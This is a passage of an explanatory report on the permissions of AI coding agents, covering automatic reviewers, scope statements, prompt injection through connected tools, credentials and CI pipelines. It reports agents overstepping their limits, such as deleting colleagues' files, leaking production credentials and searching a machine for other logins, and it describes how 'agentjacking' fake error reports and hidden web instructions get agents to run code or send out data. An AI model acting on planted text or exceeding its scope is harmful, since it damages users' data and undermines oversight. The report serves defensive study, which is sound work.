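More context didn't reliably help. Across the ten configurations, the common reviewer missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with its normal input, 62% when it also read tool results, and 59% when it had both tool results and each object's current owner and status. The extra information did reduce false blocks, from 25% to 16%. Some models improved and others got worse.

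Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared only in the reference answer, not in the request or any earlier tool result. An agent may know that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, without knowing that the user wants to keep it.

The researchers therefore added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. For branches, the sentence named the protected branches instead of a part of the software. The reviewers then judged the same recorded actions again.

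| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% over two runs | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell, which is unusual. A stricter reviewer normally has fewer misses but more false blocks, as Claude Opus 5.5 did by refusing. Adding one sentence of missing information reduced errors more than any change of model. Only Codex's fall in false blocks could plausibly be due to chance.

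### Deleting old experiment files

One of the study's examples is a request to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The request doesn't specify whose files. In a simplified version, suppose the development storage holds three old files from those tickets, and the user is called Alex:

| File | Original request | Request limited to Alex's login files in development storage |
|---|---|---|
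| Alex's file for the login software | Delete | Delete |
| A colleague's file for the login software | Seems to allow deletion | Keep, wrong owner |
| Alex's file for the billing software | Seems to allow deletion | Keep, wrong part of the software |

In the study, an agent given the original request proposed deleting another user's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. With the ownership limit added, the reviewer blocked the same action.

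The added sentence doesn't list the files, so the reviewer still has to find out who owns each one. This is easy if the owner's name is in the file name but impossible if the command contains only a number. When jobs were cancelled by number, the common reviewer missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations if it had the rules but no tool results, and 4% if it also had tool results. Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer, so Claude Code would have to look up the owner and supply it separately.

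In Codex, by contrast, the reviewer approved some actions even though it had rated them as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A clearer request can't fix this, so OpenAI would have to change how the reviewer combines the two ratings.

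### What a miss means when nobody stated the rule

Suppose Alex and a team leader send the same request about the same storage, but Alex means only their own files and the team leader means everyone's. A reviewer that sees only the request and the storage records can't be right for both. If it approves deleting a colleague's file for Alex, the benchmark records a miss, even though the reviewer hasn't misread anything. The 93% for Codex is therefore a poor measure of the reviewer's judgment.

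It is a better measure of what can happen to the user, because a colleague's deleted file is lost whether or not the request mentioned it. A reviewer also doesn't have to allow an action whenever it is in doubt. Anthropic's published policy for auto mode has rules against changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create, so a reviewer that knew a file belonged to somebody else would have grounds to block its deletion until the user clarified the request. The missing rule therefore excuses some of the 132 misses, but not necessarily all of them.

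The scope statements also made the reviewers' task unusually easy, since the researchers wrote them from the same reference answers that determined the labels. The low miss rates show how well the reviewers apply a complete and correct rule. Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken rules, which real users would often write. They cite another team's experiment that clarified only the environment. Agents in that experiment still acted on the wrong target in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

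These findings are compatible with the 89% catch rate that Anthropic reported for clearly dangerous commands. The tests of auto mode differ in what made an action wrong:

| Test | What made the action wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hired testers | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Anthropic's real overeager actions | It went beyond what an employee wanted | 17% |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only | It affected an object outside the reference answer | 70% |
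| Yang and colleagues, original requests | The same | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same, but with the rule in the request | 8% |

The tests used different versions of Claude Code, so the exact gaps between their results mean little. But a reviewer can recognise a command that sends out passwords without knowing much about the user. Deleting one old file from development storage looks routine, and whether it is wrong depends on who owns the file and what the user meant. A company that reads only the first row of this table would expect too much from auto mode on maintenance work.

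### When the agent guesses

Stating the scope also affects what the agent attempts. Yang and colleagues had the three agents redo all 128 maintenance tasks with the scope statements, and none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file it wasn't allowed to change. This may be the study's most useful result for users, because a reviewer has no out-of-scope actions to catch if the agent stays within the request.

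Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found the same effect in reverse. When they removed the statement of what the user authorised from otherwise identical tasks, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They warn test designers that if the prompt spells out the limits, the agent may only be matching the text, and the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits itself. That matters for research, but a developer who wants to keep a database probably doesn't mind whether the agent inferred the limit or read it in the prompt.

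*SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its harmless tasks, across combinations of four agents and five models. In one example, a user asked the agent only to move a database to a new format, and all four agent–model pairs shown leaked production credentials. The paper's method searches for situations that provoke this behaviour, so 19.51% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work.

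Agents could ask the user instead of guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they guess, using 2,208 requests based on 69 kinds of maintenance work, without approval prompts. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within scope. When the target was vaguest, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, only 8.6% were. The benchmark accepts just one of those objects as correct, so an agent that guesses will often fail. But the agent could see that several objects fitted, so guessing was a mistake even if the missing information wasn't its fault.

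Higher stakes hardly made the agents more cautious. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems. How often they asked depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38–45%. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source agent. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. They tested mostly small or older models, so current ones may ask more sensibly.

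### Three ways to state the scope

Somebody has to supply the missing rules, and each way of doing it has a different cost.

| Method | Who sets the limits | What enforces them | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | The user, before work starts | The agent and the reviewer, both models | The user has to foresee the limits |
| Policy drafted from the request | A model drafts, the user confirms | A model or ordinary code | The user may confirm a wrong guess |
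| Rules in ordinary code | The user, a developer or an organisation | Software that makes no judgments | Exact rules and accurate records |

The simplest written limit is to name the target, which takes a few seconds and nearly eliminated out-of-scope proposals in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A team can also put standing limits in its project instructions or in the reviewer's policy, such as a rule that agents may delete only files belonging to the person who asked. But people don't know which limits they will need. The user who asked for a clean-up probably forgot that the server held other people's branches, and so wouldn't have thought to write a rule about those branches.

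People may also avoid deciding in advance what to allow, even when they have a form for it. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, participants who wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's unrequested behaviour than those who approved each action. Most of their rules said "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but writing them took most of the time they saved. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

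A model can draft the limits instead. Before deleting anything, an agent could check the storage, find that the files belong to two people, and ask Alex to confirm that it should delete only Alex's. The answer would then serve as the scope statement for the rest of the task. Asking the user one specific question when it is easy to answer seems much better than making a general request for a policy.

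Of the 21 proposed systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, 12 try to save the user effort in similar ways. Five predict a policy from the request or its context, one learns from the user's past decisions, and six let the user write rules in ordinary language. The weakness of prediction is that the model starts from the same incomplete request. If it wrongly assumes that Alex means everyone's files, the draft policy will contain that mistake, and Alex will have to notice it. Two of the systems also change their policy after each answer and don't let the user prevent or undo the change, so one hasty answer could apply to every later task. Yang and colleagues suggest asking the user when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how many questions this would take.

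Rules in ordinary code don't depend on how a model interprets a request when it acts. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a system in which a user gives each agent a recorded delegation, limited to certain resources and conditions such as an expiry time. If that agent hands part of the job to another, the second agent's access can only be narrower. Software checks the whole chain of delegations whenever an agent tries to use a resource. In the storage example, the software would look up the file's owner and block the agent from deleting a colleague's file, regardless of how the agent worded the command or what it inferred from the request.

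That check needs accurate records of who owns each file and which part of the software it belongs to. Somebody has to translate "my old files" into those terms, and the software will enforce a bad translation as strictly as a good one. Ibrahim and Li provide mathematical proofs and measure how much the checks slow a system down, but neither shows whether people can set the right limits.

Using a model for the translation makes this easier but brings back some of the uncertainty. Yan also built a program in which a model sorts tools into categories such as "delete" or "spend", and ordinary code applies the user's rules to each category. In a simulation where the user had banned a category, 14% of the tools in that category got through because the model had mislabelled them. The ban also blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

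Twelve of the surveyed systems enforce policies without a model's judgment, though three do so by asking the user. Eleven define their policies formally, for example with labels that separate private from public data. Of the systems that save the user effort, five also enforce policies without relying on a model, and two have formal policies. Michael and Roesner think one system could combine formal policies, enforcement without a model, and low user effort, and two came close. AC4A accepts rules in ordinary language but has no fully defined formal system behind them, and PRUDENTIA has formal labels and firm enforcement but asks the user too often.

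Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. This is a serious limitation for coding work, where the scope often changes partway through. For example, a developer who limited the agent to the login files would have to revise that limit if the repair turned out to need a newer library.

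## Instructions hidden in data from connected tools

Even a precise request can lead to an unauthorised action if the agent follows instructions that other people have put in the data it reads. In the login job, the developer might tell the agent to look up the failure in the team's error tracker. The reports it finds go into the same prompt as the developer's request, and a stranger may have written some of them.

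### How MCP brings outside text to the model

A developer connects an agent to an outside service by setting up an MCP server, a program that provides tools for tasks such as listing unresolved errors or fetching a support ticket. The harness adds a description of each tool to the prompt. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server. The server queries the service, often with the developer's login, and returns text, which the harness appends to the prompt as it would any command's output.

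Different services let different people put text there:

| Source | Why an agent reads it | Who can write in it |
|---|---|---|
| Error tracker | To find and repair crashes | Often anyone, because a website has to report errors from its visitors' browsers |
| Public issue tracker | To see what needs fixing | Anyone with an account |
| Support tickets | To reproduce a customer's problem | Any customer |
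| Web pages and online documentation | To learn how a library works | The site's owner, and sometimes anyone who can post a comment |
| Internal wiki | To follow the team's conventions | Employees and invited guests |

A developer can't always spot hidden instructions by looking at where the text came from. SecurityWeek reports that an outsider could hide instructions for GitHub Copilot in an issue description, where a person viewing the page wouldn't notice them.

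A developer who approves the error tracker's tool has agreed to let the agent read error reports, but not to let it do whatever a report recommends. People easily confuse the two because the text really does come from the tracker's server, although somebody else may have submitted it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes agents making the same mistake, treating whatever arrives through MCP as "authoritative system output". Tenet considers this a limitation of the models that no patch can remove, and United Nations University likewise calls it an open problem across the industry.

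The agent can't ignore everything it reads from a connected tool, because it needs some of that information to do its task. If a bug report names the function that crashed, the agent should examine that function. But a false statement can influence the agent's actions as effectively as an instruction. For example, a report that wrongly blames an outdated library gives the agent a reason to install another one.

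### Agentjacking

Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents, published its post in June 2026 and named the attack "agentjacking". The attack used Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from running software. The key for submitting reports to Sentry is public by design, so an outsider can submit false ones. Tenet made its false reports resemble Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched a false report, mistook its advice for Sentry's and ran Tenet's chosen program with the developer's access. The program was harmless, but a criminal could have used one that collected passwords and keys.

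Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the affected agents. Sentry blocked one piece of text that Tenet had used but, The Hacker News reports, declined to fix the underlying problem.

Tenet says that the attack succeeded 85% of the time and that 2,388 organisations were exposed, meaning that their public keys would accept a false report. According to Forkast, Tenet found these organisations by passive scanning, and only 71 were among the million most popular websites, so most of the others probably have little traffic. An organisation is in danger only if it also meets three conditions that the count doesn't reflect: it has connected an agent to Sentry, somebody asks that agent to look into errors, and nothing stops the agent from running the command.

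The 85% success rate is harder to interpret. The Hacker News reports it as the result of tests on more than 100 organisations with several popular agents, while Forkast ties it to Claude Code alone. Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on its false reports, whereas Hackread's *Agentjacking* says this happened at more than 100 organisations. These are different counts, because one organisation can have many agents. If about 100 is the number of successes, it also can't be the number of tests behind an 85% success rate. Without the number of attempts on each agent, readers can't use the 85% to compare products or estimate how often a criminal would succeed.

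The tests are still better evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own laptop. Hackread reports that the harmless program ran on Windows, Macs and automated cloud systems at real organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. So some companies had connected agents in a way that let an outsider's report cause them to run code.

The tests don't show that anyone has used the method for theft, and CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether anyone has. *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that no actual incidents had come to light by mid-June. It also says Tenet had raised $6 million to launch a product that predicts and blocks harmful agent actions, so the company had a commercial reason to make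 the danger look large. In August, Tenet reported another attack, which it calls "ghostjacking", in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic. Tenet claims that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

There is better evidence that people are planting instructions on websites. In Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*, the security company Forcepoint reports finding hidden instructions for AI models on live sites. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* summarises a discovery that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, announced on 5 December 2026. Unit 42 found 531 web domains hosting the same file, which contains instructions for coding agents to copy a project's whole saved history to an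 unfamiliar server, supposedly as a backup. Nearly all the sites with a recorded address used two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, which points more to one operator than to a widespread practice. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

### Why every step can look permitted

Suppose the agent in the login job comes across a false error report, and the developer has written a broad allow rule for installing and running packages. The usual checks find nothing wrong:

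| What the agent does | Why the checks allow it | Who chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches unresolved errors | The developer approved the tracker's tool | The developer |
| Reads the login code | Reading inside the project needs no approval | The agent, for the developer's task |
| Downloads and runs a diagnostic program | The allow rule covers the command, and the network settings allow the site it comes from | Whoever wrote the false report |

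The account, the tool and the command are all allowed. The problem is in the last column, which a permission rule can't take into account. Banning the third action wouldn't be right either, because the team's own instructions might tell the agent to run that kind of program after a crash.

Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain" and argues that security software misses the attack because every action in it is authorised. "Permitted" would be more accurate, because the developer asked for a repair and gave the agent the means to make one, but never agreed to let a stranger choose the program. The same problem arose with Hardy's compiler, which was permitted to write to the billing file.

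Reviewing each connection separately doesn't reveal the danger. Sentry's MCP server only retrieves reports, and the agent's shell, which can run programs on the developer's machine, would never have received the false report without that server. Someone who approves the two on different days could reasonably think both decisions were safe.

An approval prompt lets the developer stop the third action, but the developer probably won't recognise the need to. Claude Code's shell prompt doesn't show where the idea for a command came from. A developer who has just asked for an error to be fixed expects diagnostic commands, and would have to notice that this one came from an outsider's report.

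### Tracking where text came from

The obvious remedy is to record where each piece of text came from. Most simply, the harness can put a marker around every tool result and instruct the model to treat the contents as information only. This is easy to add, but the marker is just more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow the instruction. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents in Tenet's tests ran the program even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

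The marker also has to identify the right author. In Tenet's tests, a "from Sentry" label would have been accurate but unhelpful, because both the genuine and the false advice arrived through Sentry. To separate them, the service would have to report which fields it filled in itself and which an outsider could control.

Software outside the model can enforce labels more firmly. It could mark a report as an outsider's work, carry that mark over to any action based on the report, and require the developer's approval before that action runs. This works well in conventional programs, where software can follow a value from one variable to the next. It is much harder with a language model, because the whole prompt can influence each word the model produces. A cautious system would have to mark everything the agent does after it reads one outside report. The developer would then get an approval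 request for every command and soon stop reading them.

A less strict system could look for direct copying. If a program's name appears only in an outsider's report and then in a command, the harness can ask the user about it. This would catch the simplest cases of agentjacking, but an agent can act on outside text without repeating any of it. For example, a false report might claim that a security check causes a crash, and the agent might turn the check off with a command it already knew. The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger would show users the origins of the data behind an action, though it too depends on the software connecting the right events.

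### Screening text and checking the user's request

Instead of labelling outside text, a vendor can try to detect attacks in it. Claude Code scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones. Scanning can work even when the text's author is unknown, but only if the scan recognises the attack. Sentry's filter blocks one piece of text, so it won't stop an attacker who words the report differently. The file that Unit 42 found includes safety advice, which makes it read like responsible software documentation. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes an October finding, also reported by The Register, that a hostile web page could make GitHub Copilot CLI leak a project's production secrets when it ran without approval prompts. The attack used hidden instructions in a form that safety filters couldn't read.

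A very strict scan would flag legitimate text, because documentation is full of commands to run and error reports often suggest a fix. If the scan attached a warning to every command and suggested fix, either the agent would ignore useful advice or the warnings would not help it identify malicious instructions.

Another defence is to withhold outside text from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with tool results. The reviewer still has to decide whether a request to "fix the unresolved errors" covers downloading a diagnostic program. Reviewers did badly on similarly open-ended requests in tests by Yang and colleagues.

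*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run a stranger's code in up to 80% of attempts when the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. This appears to be the same attack on auto mode that Rehberger described. Such a narrow request should be easier for the reviewer to judge, because it gives no grounds for running the code. Either the reviewer approved the action anyway, or the attack used a route that the reviewer doesn't check. Both possibilities are worrying for a defence that relies on the user's words.

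The user's words can be unsafe too, as in Anthropic's internal exercise, where a researcher tricked an employee into entering the harmful prompt.

### Separating reading from acting

Designers can also use separate agents for reading and acting. One agent reads the error reports but can't run commands or change files. It passes a limited result, such as the name of the broken file and the type of error, to a second agent, which repairs the code without seeing the report. Instructions that a stranger hid in the report then can't reach the agent with shell access.

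How well this works depends on what the first agent may pass on. If it can only choose from a list of known file names, it can't pass on a planted instruction. If it writes a summary in ordinary prose, the summary may include the planted instruction, which then appears to come from a trusted source. But repairs often need the exact error message and its context, so restricting the first agent's output too tightly makes the second agent less useful. Even with tight restrictions, a false report could lead the second agent to repair a file that isn't broken.

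Developers can do a rougher version of this themselves by having the agent investigate errors in read-only mode, reading its findings, and then starting a new session with a request in their own words. This keeps the original report out of the new session's prompt. The extra work would be tedious for twenty small bugs but sensible for a report from the public.

The agent that reads must have tools that can only read, and can read only what they should. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026) records that the web-page tool in GitHub Copilot 1.372.0 could also open files outside the project without the user's approval. Planted instructions could therefore have caused a leak, even though the tool appeared to be for fetching pages. An administrator who judged the tool by its name would have classed it as safe for that agent.

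### Limiting where data can go

Network limits can work even if the agent doesn't recognise the planted text. If it reads a stranger's instructions and collects the developer's passwords, a sandbox that allows only a few destinations may still prevent the passwords from leaving. CPO Magazine reports that sandboxing didn't stop agents from reading and acting on Tenet's false reports. This is unsurprising, because a sandbox restricts what a program can do, but doesn't affect the agent's decision to start it. It is more useful to know what the program could reach once it was running, which can't be determined from a general statement about sandboxing.

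The limits also have to cover every way data can leave. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a faulty check that treated some outside addresses as trusted sites, so text in an issue could lead an agent to send a login token to one of them. SecurityWeek's report on Copilot describes a different route, an editor feature that automatically downloads supporting files and could send data out when it did. A rule that covered only the agent's own web tool would not have blocked this.

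Planted instructions can also make an agent send data to an allowed destination such as GitHub, unless the team restricts which projects the agent can push to. Network limits don't prevent harm that stays on the machine, such as an agent deleting files because it read a false report that the files had caused a crash.

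## Credentials and agents that run unattended

When an action passes every check on the developer's machine, the service that receives it, such as GitHub or a cloud provider, accepts or rejects it based on the agent's credential, meaning the password, key or token that the agent presents. The service doesn't receive the user's instructions to the agent, and often it has no way to detect that an agent is involved.

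### Borrowed logins and separate identities

Most coding agents use their user's credentials. In the login job, the agent pushes with the key already saved on the developer's laptop, and the server records the push as the developer's. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that such keys and tokens work on any machine for anyone who has a copy. In 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI agents already installed there to search for them.

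Connected tools have the same weakness. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. Another survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to whoever operates it. US cybersecurity guidance recommends something similar, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

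| | Agent borrows the developer's login | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the server records | The developer pushed | The agent pushed on the developer's behalf |
| What the agent can reach | Everything the developer can | Whatever somebody has granted it |
| How to cut it off | Replace the developer's own key | Cancel the agent's credential |
| Work to set up | None | Somebody registers the agent and chooses its permissions |

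*AI Identity* (2026) describes one approach, in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token and receives a new token that names the agent and the user separately. The service can then check both.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't by itself limit what it can do. An agent with its own administrator account can delete as much as one using a human administrator's password, although the log will show more clearly who did it.

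### Narrow tokens that expire

A token limits an agent through its scope, meaning the operations and resources it covers, and through its lifetime. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends delegation that is explicit and scoped. Asking an agent to "push the change" with the user's login meets neither condition, because the user's permission exists only in the conversation and the login covers far more than one push.

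MCP's guidance is to start with a minimal scope and request more when needed, but somebody still has to work out which scope is minimal. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published scopes for 517 APIs. Where a method lists several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. As Ibrahim and Li note, a token's contents stay fixed after the service issues it, so an agent whose task changes needs a new token.

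A short lifetime makes a stolen token less useful, but an attacker who has hijacked the session may need only seconds. NIST suggests tying the token to a private key, so that a copy doesn't work without the key. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. The vault then makes each call itself or issues a token for that one call. This prevents the agent from leaking the real credential, but the agent can still ask the vault for a call that the user didn't want.

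Expiry times are also a crude way to end access, because a token rarely expires just as the work finishes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws access when the subtask that needed it ends. In one example, an agent needs a second source file partway through a change. PORTICO grants access to the file, then withdraws that access once the tests pass.

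PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to reuse withdrawn access, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew access allowed all ten, as expected. More usefully, both systems did equally well on the tasks, so withdrawing access didn't get in the agent's way. But the tests were small and controlled, and PORTICO needs a written contract that states which resources a job may use and when access to them ends, which few developers would write for a bug fix.

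### What a read-only token prevents

Suppose a developer asks the agent to list a repository's old branches on the shared server, and plans to decide later which ones to delete. The agent only has to read, so the developer gives it a read-only token for that repository that expires after an hour.

The agent might misunderstand the request as a clean-up and try to delete the branches. It might also read planted instructions in a file and try to delete the main branch. Either way, the automatic reviewer may or may not notice:

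| Reviewer's decision | With the developer's login | With the read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the deletion | The branch survives | The branch survives |
| Approves the deletion | The server deletes the branch | The server refuses and the branch survives |

The server checks only whether the token includes permission to delete, so it doesn't have to work out what the developer meant or whether somebody hijacked the agent. If the token lacks that permission, the server refuses to delete the branch, even if the reviewer missed the problem.

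A read-only token doesn't limit the agent if it can find another credential with broader permissions. One agent in Anthropic's incident log searched the machine for other logins after an error, and NIST warns that agents may use forgotten credentials to gain more access. The developer's own key has to be kept where the agent can't read it, usually by running the agent in a sandbox that blocks the key file or on a separate machine. A read-only token also doesn't keep a private repository secret, because a hijacked agent can still read the code and try to send it elsewhere.

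The original login job can't use a read-only token because it ends with a push. The next best choice is a token that can write to only one repository, combined with a server rule that protects the main branch. A bad push could still damage a working branch, but the team can usually restore it.

### Sub-agents and revocation

An agent may give a sub-agent part of its job, such as reading the error reports about the failing login. That sub-agent needs to read the error tracker but not to push code. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving it only the tools and data its task requires, so that an attacker who hijacks it through a malicious report gains very little.

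Existing token standards can record each agent in a chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that this record doesn't narrow access from one agent to the next. *AIP* (2026) proposes tokens that carry the agent's identity and limits that become narrower as agents delegate work. Checking a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in the faster of two implementations, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

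*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that cryptography can stop a sub-agent from expanding its permissions, but that a model may have chosen the initial scope. If the model chose badly, the cryptography enforces that mistake for every agent in the chain. Services also describe permissions in different terms, so software can't always tell whether one service's scope is narrower than another's.

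Revocation, which means cancelling access before it expires, is complicated when two users have delegated work to the same sub-agent, because one user's withdrawal shouldn't necessarily cut off the other. VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, preserves access to a shared agent while at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

Revocation also can't recover what an agent has already taken. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of a saved result that remains after access to its source ends and a sub-agent that keeps working after its parent has changed the plan. After an incident, somebody has to cancel the agent's token and also find out what the agent read and what it started.

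### Action logs and OpenAI's managed settings

That investigation needs logs that connect each action to a person and a request. A server's log might show that Alice's key was used to delete a branch at 14:02, but not whether Alice, her agent or a thief used it, or what Alice had asked for.

OpenAI gets the missing information from Codex's own logs, which record prompts, approvals and tool results. When security software on an employee's machine reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent reads these logs to find out what the employee asked for. Its analysis helps the security team separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation. Such logs will contain any password that someone pasted into a prompt, so they need protection too.

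OpenAI also requires employees to sign in through ChatGPT and the company's own workspace, which puts their Codex activity in its compliance logs. Codex keeps its login and MCP tokens in the operating system's credential store. Administrators can test different configurations by team, and their settings apply whether an employee uses the desktop app, the command-line tool or the editor extension.

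These measures make credentials harder to steal and activity easier to trace, but they don't narrow what a credential permits. One of OpenAI's sample rules lets Codex view pull requests through GitHub's command-line tool without approval. The rule restricts the command, but the GitHub login behind it may allow much more. With a read-only token, GitHub would enforce the limit too.

Logs from the harness are only as reliable as the harness. Ganesan proposes that a separate program, outside the agent's control, hold the agent's keys and sign a record of every request it authorises or refuses. Each record would link to the previous one, so a missing record would be noticeable. Local file edits don't use a credential, so the program would still depend on the harness to report them. Ganesan hasn't built the full system.

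### When nobody is there to answer

Agents increasingly run in build pipelines, where a server starts a job automatically at a scheduled time or when somebody opens an issue or proposes a change. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 196,000 active GitHub repositories and found agent workflows in the histories of 6,345. It classified 38% of the 9,265 workflows still present as code review, 34% as sorting issues and only 6% as writing code.

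These jobs run with the repository owner's secrets, although the text they process may come from anyone. Among workflows that start from an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly set permissions for the job's token. The rest get the repository's default permissions, which may be narrow, but the difference suggests that owners think more about who can start the agent than about what it can do afterwards.

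A GitHub trigger can expose a repository's secrets to a job started by an outsider's proposed change. Restrictions on who can start a job arguably matter most in workflows that use this trigger, but they are weaker there. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows that use it, and only 55% restrict who can start the job. The researchers read the workflow files but did not observe the jobs running, so they may have missed protections set elsewhere.

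Restricting who can start a job doesn't control who wrote the text the agent reads. A trusted maintainer might, for example, ask the agent to sort an issue written by a stranger. The owner therefore also has to decide which secrets the job can access. A job that labels issues doesn't need the key that publishes releases, and without access to that key, the agent can't leak it even if it follows malicious instructions in an issue.

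An agent can also leak secrets through the job's ordinary output. Ganesan describes a 2026 case in which the title of a proposed change hijacked several pipeline agents and made them leak secrets through the code-hosting site, which network limits have to leave open.

Owners also have to decide what happens when the agent needs approval and nobody can give it. If the job stops, the owner may find nothing done the next morning, but letting it proceed without approval makes the approval step pointless. Claude Code refuses the action and continues with the rest of the job, which is a sensible compromise when the remaining work doesn't depend on that action.

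A person can also approve the action remotely. In Ganesan's design, the user signs a mandate in advance that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the date its authority ends. Routine actions within the mandate go ahead without further approval. For a high-risk action, the user sees a summary on their phone, and their approval covers only that action. This could work well for publishing a release, but an agent that asked forty times a night would soon recreate approval fatigue.

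### Novee's findings in the vendors' pipelines

In August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in the pipeline integrations of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue filed by an outsider could compromise an automated workflow. SC Media lists credential theft and repository changes among the possible results. The underlying mistake was letting jobs that held secrets act on text that any outsider could submit.

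One of the related flaws, CVE-2026-12537, is the maximum-severity fault in Gemini CLI that Google had fixed in April. Google's explanation, given in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), is that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder in unattended runs, without anyone approving it. The owner now has to mark the folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's settings. Google also fixed the automatic-approval mode, which had ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted commands.

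The fix leaves the owner to decide whether to trust the folder. If a job handles only trusted collaborators' work, Google tells the owner to declare the folder trusted. If it handles outsiders' work, the owner should first follow Google's advice on securing the job, then make the same declaration. After the update, pipelines that relied on automatic trust don't load their project settings until the owner makes this declaration. An owner in a hurry can make it without securing the job, which would bring back much of the original risk.

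The other flaw, CVE-2026-54316, affected Claude Code's web tool. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face in advance, although outsiders can publish there. Planted instructions could therefore make Claude Code leak data through the site without a permission prompt, even if the owner had restricted the agent's tools. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, and users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared in June. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* includes a June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation.

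Google's GitHub integration normally runs the latest Gemini CLI, but according to the advisory, owners who pinned their pipeline to a particular version should upgrade it themselves. Pinning protects a pipeline from unexpected changes, but it also leaves known flaws in place until someone upgrades the agent.

### What NIST has published

The US government has started to work on agent identity but has not yet produced detailed guidance. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing standards could apply to agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, for granting access, and SPIFFE, which gives running software its own cryptographic identity. One possible test case is an agent in a software deployment pipeline.

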